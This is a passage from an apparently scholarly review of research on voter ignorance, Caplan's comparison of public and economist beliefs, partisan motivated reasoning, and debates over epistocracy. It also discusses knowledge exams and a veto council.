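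These results cast doubt on Bartels's figures for the United States without refuting them. Althaus argues that being well informed includes habits of thought that take a long time to acquire, so someone who learns the candidates' positions in October may lack the habits of someone who has followed politics for thirty years. Sekhon also does not claim that Americans vote well. If informed and uninformed voters make the same mistake, comparing their votes will not reveal it.

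He thinks survey data can't show who would have won if everyone had been informed. Candidates facing informed voters would make different promises and run different advertisements, and other candidates might stand. An informed-preference estimate doesn't capture these changes because it assumes the same campaign, which politicians designed for the voters they had.

### Which facts count

Most of these studies measure general knowledge, such as who holds which office. Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, instead tested knowledge of facts relevant to particular policies, such as whether crime was rising and how much of the federal budget went to foreign aid. Some of his evidence came from experiments in which a random half of respondents were told such a fact before giving their opinion. Random assignment removes the problem of the two teachers, because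 those told the fact differed from the others only by chance.

Learning the facts changed many people's opinions, an effect that general knowledge scores did not capture. People with the most general knowledge responded most strongly. Someone who can name the Speaker of the House may therefore still be wrong about the crime rate, and setting that person's quiz score to the maximum does not correct the error. Estimates based on general knowledge may miss some of ignorance's effect on opinion, although unmeasured traits also inflate these estimates.

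Other facts have had no such effect. Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin reported in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (2019) that telling Americans the true size of the immigrant population did not change their attitudes to immigrants. Many people who overestimate the number may do so because they already dislike immigration. A survey can therefore find that many people are wrong in the same direction, even though the error does not affect what they want.

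The analyst's choice of facts can therefore shape the answer. Like Somin, Ahlstrom-Vij defends general quizzes by arguing that people who know obscure facts usually know useful ones too. That defence is weaker when the method is used to correct public opinion. Ahlstrom-Vij, for example, proposes letting such estimates decide elections, and Caplan uses the method to estimate what people would believe if they had an economist's training. In Ahlstrom-Vij's example, adjusting for the answers that 2,194 people in Britain gave to six quiz questions raised estimated support for staying in the European Union from 49.4 to 54.5 percent, enough to reverse the result among them.

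One analyst might quiz voters on how much a steel tariff would add to the price of a car, and another on how many people find work within a year of a mill closing. A voter could use either fact. Voters who know the price increase may be more likely to oppose the tariff, and those who know how many people find work may be more likely to support it, so the two analysts could find informed majorities on opposite sides.

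## Systematic errors about economics

Caplan's claim that voters' errors compound rests mainly on a survey in which ordinary Americans and professional economists answered the same questions. This comparison can reveal mistakes that well-informed and badly informed voters share, which informed-preference estimates miss. But it shows that voters are mistaken only if the economists are right.

### The 1996 survey

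The Washington Post, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard University ran the Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy in 1996. According to *What Makes People Think like Economists* (Caplan 2001), interviewers telephoned 250 economists and 1,510 members of the public, whose numbers were dialled at random. The economists were a random sample of American Economic Association members who had a doctorate, worked full-time as economists and specialized in domestic policy.

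Caplan analysed 37 questions that both groups answered. For 18 of them, the interviewer read out a possible reason why the economy was "not doing better than it is", and respondents said whether it was a major reason, a minor reason or not a reason at all. Other questions were about whether things such as trade agreements were good or bad for the economy, or how incomes had changed over 20 years.

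Immigration produced one of the largest disagreements. According to Caplan's Cato Unbound essay, 47 percent of noneconomists thought "too many immigrants" was a major reason for the economy's weakness, while 80 percent of economists thought it was not a reason at all. Caplan's *Sociotropes, Systematic Bias, and Political Failure* gives the average answers to all 37 questions. The table shows the averages for nine of them, scored 0 for "not a reason", 1 for a minor reason and 2 for a major one.

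| Possible reason | Public | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Companies are sending jobs overseas | 1.59 | 0.48 |
| Education and job training are inadequate | 1.56 | 1.61 |
| Foreign aid spending is too high | 1.53 | 0.14 |
| Taxes are too high | 1.50 | 0.77 |
| Business profits are too high | 1.27 | 0.18 |
| Technology is displacing workers | 1.26 | 0.27 |
| There are too many immigrants | 1.23 | 0.22 |
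| The government regulates business too much | 1.23 | 0.97 |
| Business productivity is growing too slowly | 1.18 | 1.43 |

The two groups agreed on some questions. They gave almost the same answers about education, and their average answers about how much a president can do to improve the economy were identical.

### Caplan's four biases

Caplan (2007), in *The 4 Boneheaded Biases of Stupid Voters*, sorts the public's mistakes into four groups.

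Anti-market bias is a tendency to underestimate the economic benefits of markets. Gasoline prices had risen shortly before the survey, and only about a quarter of the public attributed the rise to supply and demand, compared with almost nine in ten economists. Most of the public blamed oil companies' desire for higher profits. Greed alone is a poor explanation, since the companies were presumably just as greedy before the price rose.

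Anti-foreign bias is a tendency to underestimate the benefits of dealing with foreigners. Caplan borrows an example from the economist Steven Landsburg, who wrote that America can make cars by building them in Detroit or by growing wheat in Iowa and shipping it across the Pacific in exchange for Toyotas. Caplan thinks alarm about trade depends more on distrust of the foreign country than on the amount of trade. The United States imported more from Canada than from Mexico every year from 1985 to 2004, but trade with Mexico caused more alarm.

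Make-work bias is a tendency to underestimate the benefits of saving labor. In 1800 it took nearly 95 of every 100 Americans to feed the country. By the time Caplan was writing it took about 3, which freed the others to make things that nobody previously had time to make. Caplan accepts that a worker who loses a job is harmed while others benefit, but he thinks the public sees the lost job and overlooks the gain.

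Pessimistic bias is a tendency to overestimate economic problems and underestimate how well the economy has done and will do. *Bridging the Gap between the Public's and Economists' Views of the Economy* (Blendon 1997), an academic article on the survey, also found that the public was more pessimistic than economists about what had happened to the average family. But economists were somewhat pessimistic too. On a scale where 0 meant that the average worker's wages had fallen behind the cost of living over 20 years and 1 meant that they had kept up, economists averaged 0.76 and the public 0.34.

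Caplan explains these errors by rational irrationality, but the survey measured only what people believed, not why they believed it.

### Whether economists' own interests explain the gap

Economists might disagree with the public because they are well paid and secure, or because of their politics. In the 1996 sample, 95 percent of the economists were men, and their incomes were much higher than the public's.

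Caplan tested these explanations by running a regression for each question, predicting a person's answer from their income, job security, past and expected income growth, education, age, sex, race, party and ideology, and from whether they were an economist. With the other factors accounted for, being an economist still made a statistically significant difference on 31 of the 37 questions. It should have made little difference if high incomes explained economists' views. The exceptions were the questions on education and training, regulation, saving, the president's influence, inequality, and the current state of the economy.

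Income had almost no connection with economic beliefs. Caplan estimated that, among otherwise similar people, 33 percent of the poorest and 31 percent of the richest would call excessive regulation a major problem. Education mattered much more. He estimated that 69 percent of the least educated saw immigration as a major problem, compared with 26 percent of the most educated. Politics did not explain the gap between economists and the public either. The typical economist was a moderate Democrat, so accounting for party and ideology made the gap slightly larger.

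The adjustments shrank some gaps more than others. The gap on immigration fell from 1.01 points to 0.70 and the gap on taxes from 0.73 to 0.30, but the gap on business profits fell only from 1.09 to 0.93. In his replies to critics, Caplan put the average adjusted gap between economists and the public at 0.52 points on a two-point scale, compared with 0.30 between very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. The averages he had published in 2002 imply a smaller adjusted gap of about 0.44, down from 0.60 before adjustment, but this is still much larger than the gap between left and right.

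Registered voters held almost the same beliefs as otherwise similar people who had not registered, so nonvoters do not explain the gap between economists and the public. The regressions are good evidence that economists are not merely defending their own class or party. But they can't separate what economists have learned from assumptions the profession shares, since both would make economists differ from everyone else.

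### Economists as the standard

Several contributors to the 2008 Critical Review symposium on Caplan's book criticized his use of economists as the standard for judging the public's beliefs. Bennett and Friedman argued that he had shown only that the public disagreed with economists, who can be wrong. They wanted him to demonstrate the public's errors directly. Caplan answered that his book did repeat the classic economic arguments, and that it was hard to see what would count as evidence of error if massive disagreement with experts did not.

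The economist Arjo Klamer pointed out that Caplan himself disputed his colleagues' usual view that voters are rational in his book. A post on the economics website Econlib raised the similar question of why the public's disagreement with economists counted as "bias" when Caplan's had no such label. Caplan replied that he had never treated the consensus as infallible. He presumes it is correct and expects anyone who disagrees, including himself, to make the case. That is a sensible rule for deciding what to believe, but a veto would need a stronger justification, because it would impose the consensus on people who might have good reasons to reject it.

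The philosopher Gerald Gaus doubted that economists could predict the effects of policies at all. He cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose long study found that many experts made poor forecasts. Caplan replied that Tetlock had deliberately left out easy questions. If the government caps the price of gasoline far below the market price, economists can't say exactly how long the queues will be, but they know there will be queues, and Caplan argued that much of the public does not. This is a good defence of economists on questions where they agree. It supports their authority only on those questions, though, and a council of economists with a veto would also have to rule on difficult ones, such as whether a small tariff is worth its cost.

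Two other critics questioned how much the disagreements matter. The economist Donald Wittman argued that economists and the public often agree that a problem exists and differ only about its size. The political scientist Paul Quirk noted that the public rates almost every problem as more serious than economists do, a difference that may not affect policy. Caplan replied that people who think a problem is major will want more drastic action.

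Quirk's point fits the answers on regulation well. The public scored regulation higher than economists did, but ranked it near the bottom of the 18 problems, while economists ranked it fairly near the top. Quirk's point does not explain the answers on foreign aid, which the public ranked tied for sixth and economists ranked last.

### Facts mixed with values

The answers to some of the survey's questions depend partly on values. Someone who thinks a healthy economy gives ordinary workers a fair share might call high executive pay a major problem, even if she agrees with economists about its effect on growth. The economist David Colander objected that economists have no special authority on questions of value.

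Caplan answered that most political disputes mix values with beliefs about what a policy will do. He cited a 1996 Gallup poll that asked half its sample whether to raise the minimum wage from $4.25 an hour to $5.15, and 81 percent were in favor. The other half was asked whether to raise it if that meant fewer jobs for low-paid workers, and only 40 percent were in favor. The two halves presumably had similar values, so beliefs about jobs made a large difference to whether people supported the increase.

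The poll shows that beliefs matter, but it doesn't show which belief is correct. In a 2019 study of 138 state minimum wage increases, Doruk Cengiz and colleagues found that the number of low-wage jobs remained almost unchanged over the following five years. A voter in 1996 who expected a modest increase in the minimum wage to eliminate few jobs may have been closer to the truth than many economists of the time.

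Wittman also suggested that some people justify their dislike of foreigners with economic reasons. Caplan found that opinions on how much immigration to allow were much more closely related to beliefs about its effect on growth than to left-right ideology. But this does not settle the question, because ideology is a poor measure of dislike for immigrants, and people who dislike immigrants may be more willing to believe that immigrants harm the economy. Hopkins, Sides and Citrin found that correcting people's estimates of the immigrant population did not change their attitudes, which gives Wittman some support.

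### Different answers to a different question

Economists and the public may also understand the same question differently. *Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) compared the answers of a panel of 41 economists at elite universities with those of samples of about 1,000 American households. Across 19 questions asked in 2011 and 2012, the share who agreed differed between the two groups by an average of 35 percentage points. The difference was still 30 points when the public sample included only Democrats who trusted markets, whose general political views resembled the economists'.

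| Statement | Public who agreed (%) | Economists who agreed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than car standards | 23 | 93 |
| "Buy American" rules help manufacturing employment | 76 | 11 |
| Americans are better off on average because of NAFTA, the trade agreement with Canada and Mexico | 46 | 95 |
| The 2009 stimulus lowered unemployment | 46 | 92 |
| The stimulus was worth its cost | 43 | 53 |
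| School vouchers would leave most students better off | 56 | 51 |

The economists distinguished between whether the stimulus lowered unemployment and whether it was worth the money. The public gave almost the same answer to both questions. Sapienza and Zingales suggest that ordinary people took the unemployment question to mean whether the stimulus was a good idea. If so, many who disagreed with the economists were not wrong about unemployment.

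The carbon tax offers better evidence that economists and the public make different assumptions. Economists may assume that the government will return the revenue to taxpayers. Sapienza and Zingales asked supporters of car standards whether they would change their minds if the government promised to cut other taxes by as much as a gasoline tax cost them. Only 17 percent said they would, and about half of those who refused did not trust the government to keep the promise. Most of the public also expected the standards to raise car prices, which means that many supporters knew the standards were not free.

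Suppose a trade agreement makes 10 people $1,000 better off and 90 people $50 worse off. The group gains $5,500 in total, so an economist can correctly say that people are better off on average, while 90 percent of them can correctly say that they have lost. Some people in the survey may have been thinking of their own losses. Of those who said NAFTA had made the average citizen worse off, 20 percent explained that they were worse off themselves. But Sapienza and Zingales found that differences of this kind could not explain the gap between economists and the public in general.

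Telling people what economists thought did little to bring their answers closer to the economists' view. Support for the carbon tax statement rose from 23 to 26 percent, and agreement that NAFTA had helped rose from 46 to 51 percent. When people heard that nearly all economists thought stock prices were hard to predict, agreement fell from 55 to 42 percent. Sapienza and Zingales took this as evidence that the gap between economists and the public is not mainly due to a lack of information. But people can hear that experts agree without understanding why, so they may still have lacked the knowledge that would have changed their minds.

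Unlike in the 1996 survey, the question wording could also differ between economists and the public. According to the Sapienza and Zingales appendix, economists read a detailed description of a voucher scheme, while the public heard only about using education money for vouchers.

### How economics has changed since 1996

Economists have also revised some of their views about trade. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that competition from Chinese imports had raised unemployment and lowered wages in the parts of the United States that made competing goods. They attributed about a quarter of the decline in American manufacturing employment from 1990 to 2007 to these imports. Many economists had expected displaced workers to find new jobs faster.

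This makes the public's answers in 1996 look less foolish. According to Caplan, 54 percent said trade agreements had cost American jobs, which was a reasonable fear for someone in a furniture-making town. But such losses don't show that trade made the country poorer, and almost all of Sapienza and Zingales's economists still thought NAFTA had benefited Americans on average. The political scientist Roderick Kiewiet and the economist Andrea Mattozzi pointed out that in 1996 even the public leaned towards calling trade agreements good for the economy. Caplan's claim is therefore easier to defend if it means that people underestimate the benefits of trade, rather than that they see none.

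A smaller and more recent comparison by the Economics Observatory found closer agreement. Across ten statements about current policy, economists and the public differed by an average of 25 percentage points among those with an opinion. Nearly everyone in both groups thought the government should secure supplies of semiconductors. The widest gap was over a ban on excessive prices during emergencies, which 80 percent of the public and 7 percent of economists thought would be good for the economy. But only 100 members of the public took part, and about 40 of them gave an opinion on that statement, so the exact figures are unreliable.

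### Inflation and housing

More recently, Stantcheva (2024) surveyed Americans about inflation and found that they blamed government and business for it. They typically did not connect it with anything good, such as lower unemployment. Binetti, Nuzzi and Stantcheva (2024), in *People's understanding of inflation*, used a more detailed survey to study what people thought caused inflation and what they thought would reduce it.

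Binetti and colleagues found that many people think raising interest rates makes inflation worse, and that some therefore want to cut rates to reduce inflation. They also found that people see no need to slow the economy to fight inflation, and that experiments did little to change these beliefs.

The belief that higher interest rates raise inflation is the clearer error. Economists broadly agree that higher rates lower inflation overall, because they discourage spending. The mistake is understandable, since higher rates also make mortgages and business loans more expensive. Turkey's president held the popular view, and the country's central bank cut rates sharply in late 2021. Inflation passed 80 percent the following year, although rising energy prices contributed. People who see no trade-off between inflation and unemployment are harder to fault, because American inflation fell steeply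 after 2022 with only a small rise in unemployment.

A clear mistake may be only one of several reasons for an opinion. According to Stantcheva's 2024 lecture *Perceptions, Mindsets and Beliefs Shaping Policy views*, support for policies on tax, climate, inflation and trade also depends on self-interest, partisanship and zero-sum thinking, the belief that one group can gain only if another loses.

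Clayton Nall, Christopher Elmendorf and Stan Oklobdzija found a similar problem in beliefs about housing in *Folk Economics and the Persistence of Political Opposition to New Housing* (2022). In three surveys of people in American cities and suburbs, only a minority said a large increase in their region's housing would lower prices or rents. Most supported price controls and subsidies, which they expected to do more than new construction to make housing affordable.

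Direct evidence suggests that these people were wrong about supply. Brian Asquith, Evan Mast and Davin Reed (2023) found that large new apartment buildings in low-income areas lowered nearby rents by about 6 percent. But the beliefs Nall and colleagues measured were weakly held, and people often gave a different answer when asked again. They blamed developers and landlords for high prices much more consistently. This resembles Graham's finding that people often work out a wrong answer on the spot.

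### Missing how other people will react

A laboratory experiment can measure voters' mistakes without relying on economists' opinions, because the experimenters know which policy will earn participants more money. *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster, 2018) tested whether people overlook how a new policy changes everyone's behavior.

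Suppose two people fish in the same lake. If both fish lightly, each earns $9, and if both fish heavily, each earns $5. If only one fishes heavily, that person earns $11 and the other earns $3. Each earns more by fishing heavily whatever the other does, so both fish heavily and earn $5 each.

Now suppose the government taxes heavy fishing by $4 and light fishing by $1. Someone who fishes lightly earns $8 if the other person also fishes lightly and $2 if the other fishes heavily. Someone who fishes heavily earns $7 or $1 in the same two cases. Light fishing is now better in both cases, so both people fish lightly and earn $8 each, even if the government wastes the money it collects. But a voter who expects everyone to keep fishing heavily will think the tax lowers earnings from $5 to $1, and will vote against it.

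Dal Bó and colleagues found that most participants voted against changes like this tax. Participants also supported changes that offered an immediate benefit but led people to behave in ways that left everyone worse off. They underestimated how much other people would adjust their behavior, and the experiment showed that this error affected their votes.

The same mistake could explain some support for rent control. A tenant can easily see that a cap would lower her rent, but she is less likely to foresee that landlords will convert apartments or build fewer of them. Voters have more time than people in a laboratory, and they can hear opponents explain the indirect effects. But the effects of real policies are much harder to work out than those in a two-person game.

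A follow-up study, *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy* (Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti, 2026), suggests a solution that leaves the decision to voters. Participants chose between a bad existing policy and a reform that would make them better off. When the reform was a tax on harmful behavior, only 27.5 percent supported it. The researchers then designed incentives to make the reform look attractive even to people who misjudged how others would react. Support rose to 41.7 percent when these incentives supplemented the tax and to 70 percent when they replaced it. Most of the increase came from people who had misjudged others' reactions.

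### Errors that do not depend on economists' opinions

Some of the public's mistakes can be checked against the record without trusting economists. A survey that Caplan cites in his Cato Unbound essay found that 41 percent of Americans thought foreign aid was one of the two largest items in the federal budget, while only 14 percent thought Social Security was. Foreign aid took up about 1 percent of the budget, and Social Security was the largest program. The error ran in one direction, toward overestimating foreign aid relative to Social Security.

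The errors in the laboratory votes are equally clear, since participants earned less than they could have. The mistakes about interest rates and housing supply are nearly as well established. Economists have to interpret the evidence, but other people can check their interpretation against actual prices and rents.

The evidence on trade and immigration supports a weaker conclusion. People probably underestimate how much both add to national income, but whether immigration was a "major reason" for the economy's weakness in 1996 is partly a matter of judgment. Calling the public's answers about profits and executive pay mistaken depends most on accepting economists' point of view, because people can disagree about what is too high while agreeing on the facts.

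## Partisan reasoning and whether knowledge cures it

In Caplan's data, better-educated people gave answers closer to those of economists, which suggests knowledge might correct voters' mistakes. But Bennett and Friedman pointed out that the most dogmatic people tend to know the most about politics. If knowledge and dogmatism go together, giving knowledgeable voters more power might do little good.

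A common explanation for dogmatism about facts is partisan motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether it suits one's party rather than by its quality. For example, someone might accept a weak study because it favors gun control but reject an equally weak study that opposes it. Motivated reasoning is hard to detect because fair-minded people who start from different beliefs will also judge the same evidence differently.

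### Two fair readers of the same study

Suppose Anna and Ben read a study which concludes that a steel tariff created jobs overall. Before reading it, Anna thought there was a 90 percent chance that the tariff had done so, and Ben thought there was a 10 percent chance. Neither prefers one answer to the other. Both know that half of such studies are sound and always reach the right conclusion, while the other half are worthless and reach either conclusion equally often.

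If the tariff created jobs, a study will say so with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. If it did not, a study will still say so with probability ½ × 0 + ½ × ½ = 0.25. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, then gives

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × 0.75/0.25.

Anna's odds rise from 9:1 to 27:1, so her confidence goes from 90 to about 96 percent. Ben's odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, so his confidence goes from 10 to 25 percent. Yet Anna puts the chance that the study is sound at 64 percent and Ben puts it at 17 percent, because a surprising conclusion is more likely to come from a bad study.

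People who rate evidence more highly when it supports their views are therefore not necessarily biased. Becoming more extreme after reading balanced evidence is more suspicious. If a second study of the same kind found that the tariff had not created jobs, Anna and Ben would go back to 90 and 10 percent, no more extreme than they were before. Misreading the numbers in a table is also suspicious, since what a table shows does not depend on whether the reader believes it.

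### Arguments about guns and affirmative action

In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), Charles Taber and Milton Lodge looked for such signs in two experiments with 262 students at Stony Brook University in New York. The students gave their views on gun control and affirmative action and took a 17-question quiz on politics. Taber and Lodge asked them to be even-handed and told them they would have to explain the issues to other students.

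In one task, students could read 8 of 16 hidden arguments, which they chose by source, such as the National Rifle Association. The third of students who knew the most about politics chose their own side's arguments 70 to 75 percent of the time. Those who opposed stricter gun control typically read six arguments from their own side and two from the other.

In the other task, everyone read four arguments on each side and rated their strength. Students generally rated their own side's arguments as stronger, as Anna and Ben might. The most knowledgeable also spent 25 to 50 percent longer on opposing arguments. In the second experiment, Taber and Lodge asked students to list their thoughts, and most of those about opposing arguments were criticisms. Although the arguments were balanced, the most knowledgeable third ended up with more extreme views (27 percent more extreme on affirmative action),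 while the least knowledgeable third mostly did not.

This is better evidence of bias, but many of the comparisons involve only about 20 students. In one exception, prior attitudes influenced the least knowledgeable third as strongly as the most knowledgeable when students in the first experiment rated arguments about gun control.

The least knowledgeable students had equally extreme opinions but showed less bias. Taber and Lodge argue that this was only because these students lacked the motivation and knowledge to defend their opinions, so they do not conclude that ignorant people are fairer. They also accept that some skepticism is reasonable, because a person who has thought hard about gun control has grounds to distrust a lobby group's arguments.

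### Misreading a table

In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested whether people misread numbers that conflict with their politics. They gave 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study and asked what the results showed. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an example of this kind of problem, about cities with and without gun control.

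| Number of cities | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| With gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Without gun control | 107 | 21 |

The correct answer is that crime was less likely to rise in cities with gun control. It rose in 223 of the 298 cities that had gun control, or 75 percent, and in 107 of the 128 that did not, or 84 percent. The table includes more cities with gun control, so comparing only the counts, 223 and 107, makes gun control seem to have failed.

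Some of Kahan's participants saw a table about a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and others saw one about a skin cream for rashes. The researchers randomly swapped the column headings, so the correct answer was sometimes that the ban or cream worked and sometimes that it did harm. Overall, 59 percent of participants got the answer wrong.

Kahan and colleagues also measured numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. About 75 percent of the most numerate tenth read the skin cream table correctly, but only 57 percent read the gun table correctly. People whose politics fitted the correct answer about guns were more likely to find it than people whose politics did not, by 25 percentage points among those with low numeracy and 45 points among those with high numeracy. The skin cream table produced no meaningful partisan gap.

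Kahan and colleagues explain this with an argument about incentives that resembles Caplan's. One person's opinion about guns has almost no effect on gun policy, but a person who holds an opinion their group rejects can lose friends or even work. People therefore have good reason to believe what their group believes, and numerate people are better at finding support for those beliefs.

The gap between 25 and 45 points is uncertain by 16 points either way. Numeracy made people considerably more accurate when the correct answer suited their politics and made little difference when it did not. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that less numerate people would judge gun policy better.

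### Attempts to repeat the result

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing Kahan's finding about numeracy. Emil Persson and colleagues tried in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), committing to a plan before they collected their data. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a philosophy paper, lists their study among those that did not find the effect. But Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count the study's results as mixed. They also cite one successful replication, in Australia, and six failures.

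Kahan and Peters had replied that some of these studies used small or unrepresentative samples. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand therefore used a high-quality national sample of 2,355 Americans, after one of the original researchers confirmed that it was representative enough. They used the same numbers as Kahan and randomly assigned each person to one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

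People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. But numeracy improved accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, Kahan's original topic, the less numerate half were 19 points more accurate when the answer suited them, and the more numerate half were only 2 points more accurate. That is the opposite of Kahan's pattern, although it could be due to chance.

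Controlling for people's prior beliefs about the policy reduced the effect only from 9.3 points to 8.1. If the survey measured those beliefs imperfectly, some of the remaining effect could still reflect different starting points, as with Anna and Ben. But Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, also found that people's answers to a problem about whether Muslim prayer rooms affect support for extremism leaned towards their existing views.

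Partisan motivated reasoning therefore probably exists, but numeracy does not seem to make it worse. It may also occur on both sides. A 2022 study by Brian Guay and Christopher Johnston found little evidence that conservatives are more prone to it than liberals, according to Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues, who re-examined the study.

Stagnaro and colleagues' results do not refute Taber and Lodge, because numeracy is different from political knowledge, and a person can have one without the other. The case against knowledgeable voters depends mostly on studies of political knowledge, and these results have little bearing on those studies.

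### When partisans hear the same argument

Persuasion experiments test more directly whether partisans resist evidence. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock analysed many experiments that randomly assigned people either to receive a persuasive message or not. People's views generally shifted slightly in the direction of the message, and by similar amounts whichever side they started on. In three large experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, Coppock and Andrew Guess also found no sign that unwelcome information made people more committed to their original view.

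An argument can persuade partisans even if their own leader rejects it. Tappin, Adam Berinsky and Rand tested this in 2023 with 4,531 Americans and 24 policy issues. Some people read arguments and evidence, some learned that their party's leader (Donald Trump or Joe Biden) took the opposite position, and some received both. The leader's position often changed opinions more than the arguments did, but the arguments were about as persuasive when people knew their leader opposed them as when they did not know the leader's view.

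These results conflict with Taber and Lodge's finding that people became more extreme after reading balanced arguments. The persuasion experiments deserve more weight on this point because their samples were much larger and more varied. They also compared people who read a message with similar people who did not. They do not rule out a milder bias, since someone who unfairly discounts an argument can still move slightly towards it.

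The experimenters also chose what people read. Outside an experiment, a gun owner who gets most of his arguments from the National Rifle Association may never see the evidence that would persuade him. Taber and Lodge's finding about which arguments people choose to read may therefore matter more for politics than their finding about how people respond to what they read.

### Would epistocracy empower the dogmatic?

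Friedman and the philosophers Michael Hannon and Paul Gunn have used research like Taber and Lodge's against epistocracy. They argue that politically knowledgeable people are usually more partisan, and that partisans are more prone to motivated reasoning. An epistocracy that selected people for their knowledge would therefore give dogmatic people more power.

A knowledge exam could select a slightly worse electorate even if knowledge improved everyone's judgment. *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?* (Gibbons 2025) summarizes a 2021 paper by Sean Ingham and David Wiens that makes this point. Suppose that uninformed people without strong party loyalty choose correctly 60 percent of the time, that being informed adds 10 percentage points, and that being strongly partisan subtracts 20. If a fifth of uninformed people are strong partisans, uninformed people choose correctly 56 percent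 of the time on average. If four fifths of informed people are strong partisans, informed people average only 54 percent.

Those numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. In *Is Epistocracy Irrational?* (2022), the philosopher Adam Gibbons argues that existing studies do not show that an epistocracy would make worse decisions. Most count people as knowledgeable if they do well on a short general quiz. An Italian study used only three questions, two of them about who held particular offices. Gibbons thinks these studies' findings may be a problem for a simple voting exam but have little bearing on a veto council whose members have expert knowledge of economics or political science. He concedes that there is no good evidence that such experts reason more fairly.

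Tetlock's study of expert forecasts gives some reason to doubt that expert knowledge ensures fair-minded reasoning. He found that accuracy depended more on how experts thought than on how much they knew, and that those committed to one big theory made worse forecasts than those who drew on many.

Gibbons's better argument is that partisanship may lead people both to learn about politics and to reason badly about it, in which case knowledge doesn't cause their bias. Some people would then be both informed and fair, and a good selection process could screen for them. In the invented example, informed people without strong party loyalty choose correctly 70 percent of the time.

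Gibbons suggests testing candidates for a veto council on how well they revise their beliefs when evidence contradicts those beliefs, and how fairly they can state views they oppose. Testing a few dozen candidates would be affordable, though testing a whole electorate would be too expensive. He also suggests relying on institutions with a good record, such as independent central banks.

An epistocracy based on a simple knowledge exam would plausibly empower more dogmatic people, but this is unproven. The objection is weaker against a carefully chosen council, although such a council's advantages are also unproven.

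### Can an exam find competent voters?

In *Finding the Epistocrats* (2022), the philosopher Brian Kogelmann doubts that any selection process could identify competent voters. He starts from Brennan's comparison between voters and jurors. Brennan objects to immoral or corrupt jurors as well as ignorant or irrational ones, but his proposed exam tests only knowledge. Kogelmann accepts that an exam could also test reasoning, but argues that people who passed could still vote for racial segregation or to take property from people without a vote. He thinks a competent voter must also know which policies are morally permissible and be willing to vote accordingly.

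No exam can test that willingness, because people can lie. A government might look for outward signs, such as volunteering. But if volunteering earned people a vote, those who wanted power would volunteer too, and it would no longer reveal much about their motives. Even a single vote could be enough to motivate them. Kogelmann compares voters to sports fans, who spend heavily on supporting a team even though their cheering hardly affects the result.

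Brennan could reply that most people already vote for what they think is good for the country. Kogelmann answers that the studies Brennan cites mainly show that voters are not selfish, which does not make them moral. One of these studies found that racial intolerance helped explain why many white Americans opposed busing children to desegregate schools.

Kogelmann's argument succeeds against anyone who promises a fully competent electorate, but it doesn't show that democracy would do better, because voters' motives aren't tested under universal suffrage either. He accepts this, and compares the two systems to cars, since a car with two faults may break down more often than one with five. Nobody knows how often an epistocracy would fail.

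He does identify one way an exam could make matters worse. Brennan himself expects that the Americans who passed would be disproportionately white, well-off, employed men. If they favored people like themselves, people who failed could not vote against them, whereas groups that rarely vote in a democracy can at least threaten to turn out.

Kogelmann's point about volunteering is also a problem for Gibbons's tests of fair-mindedness. A committed partisan who wants a seat on a veto council can learn to present the other side's case well, then ignore it once appointed.

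### The same objection to democracy

In his 2025 paper, Gibbons argues that this kind of doubt also applies to democracy. If hidden biases could cancel the benefits of an informed electorate, they could also cancel the benefits Landemore and others expect from a large and varied one. People who failed a knowledge exam would have biases too, including those of class, race and gender. Someone living under an epistocracy would therefore have no reason to expect a democracy to make better decisions.

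Gibbons accepts some uncomfortable consequences of the argument. It undermines Mill's claim that giving women the vote would lead to better results, though not his claim that excluding them was unjust. It also counts against proposals to give young people extra political power in the hope of better decisions about the distant future.

This is correct as a point about evidence. Studies of how individuals reason cannot establish which system makes better decisions, and Ingham and Wiens agree that their argument gives no reason to support universal suffrage. But that does not make the case for each system equally strong. Gibbons accepts that democracies have a good record, and even Brennan acknowledges that they protect civil liberties better than other systems and tend to be richer.

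Gibbons replies that institutions run by experts have a record too. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who finds that countries with independent central banks have lower inflation and steadier growth. But Gibbons admits in a footnote that such evidence gives little support to voting exams or veto councils. Most central banks, like the Federal Reserve, also exercise delegated power rather than override democratic decisions. His argument therefore supports some existing expert institutions, but not replacing democratic decisions with something untested.

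### Knowledge as a measure of judgment

Even if knowledgeable people are no more biased than anyone else, a knowledge test is an incomplete measure of judgment. In Stagnaro and colleagues' experiment, numerate people were more accurate than others but just as affected by their politics. In Kahan's experiment, the most numerate people did much better on the question about skin cream than on the one about guns. A test of ability may therefore predict judgment least well on the questions that divide the parties, where people most want to overrule each other.

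Partisanship can also distort estimates of informed preferences, because some effects attributed to knowledge may be effects of partisanship. Gibbons suggests also estimating what people would choose if they were highly rational, but that requires a reliable measure of rationality in politics.

Kahan's experiment suggests a more direct test. An examiner could give a would-be judge the same table twice, some weeks apart, with the headings swapped the second time. A fair judge's answer should change with the headings, whichever party the new answer suits. An AI system should face the same test even if its exam results are excellent, since it may have its own political slant.

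## Whether voters reward and punish the right things

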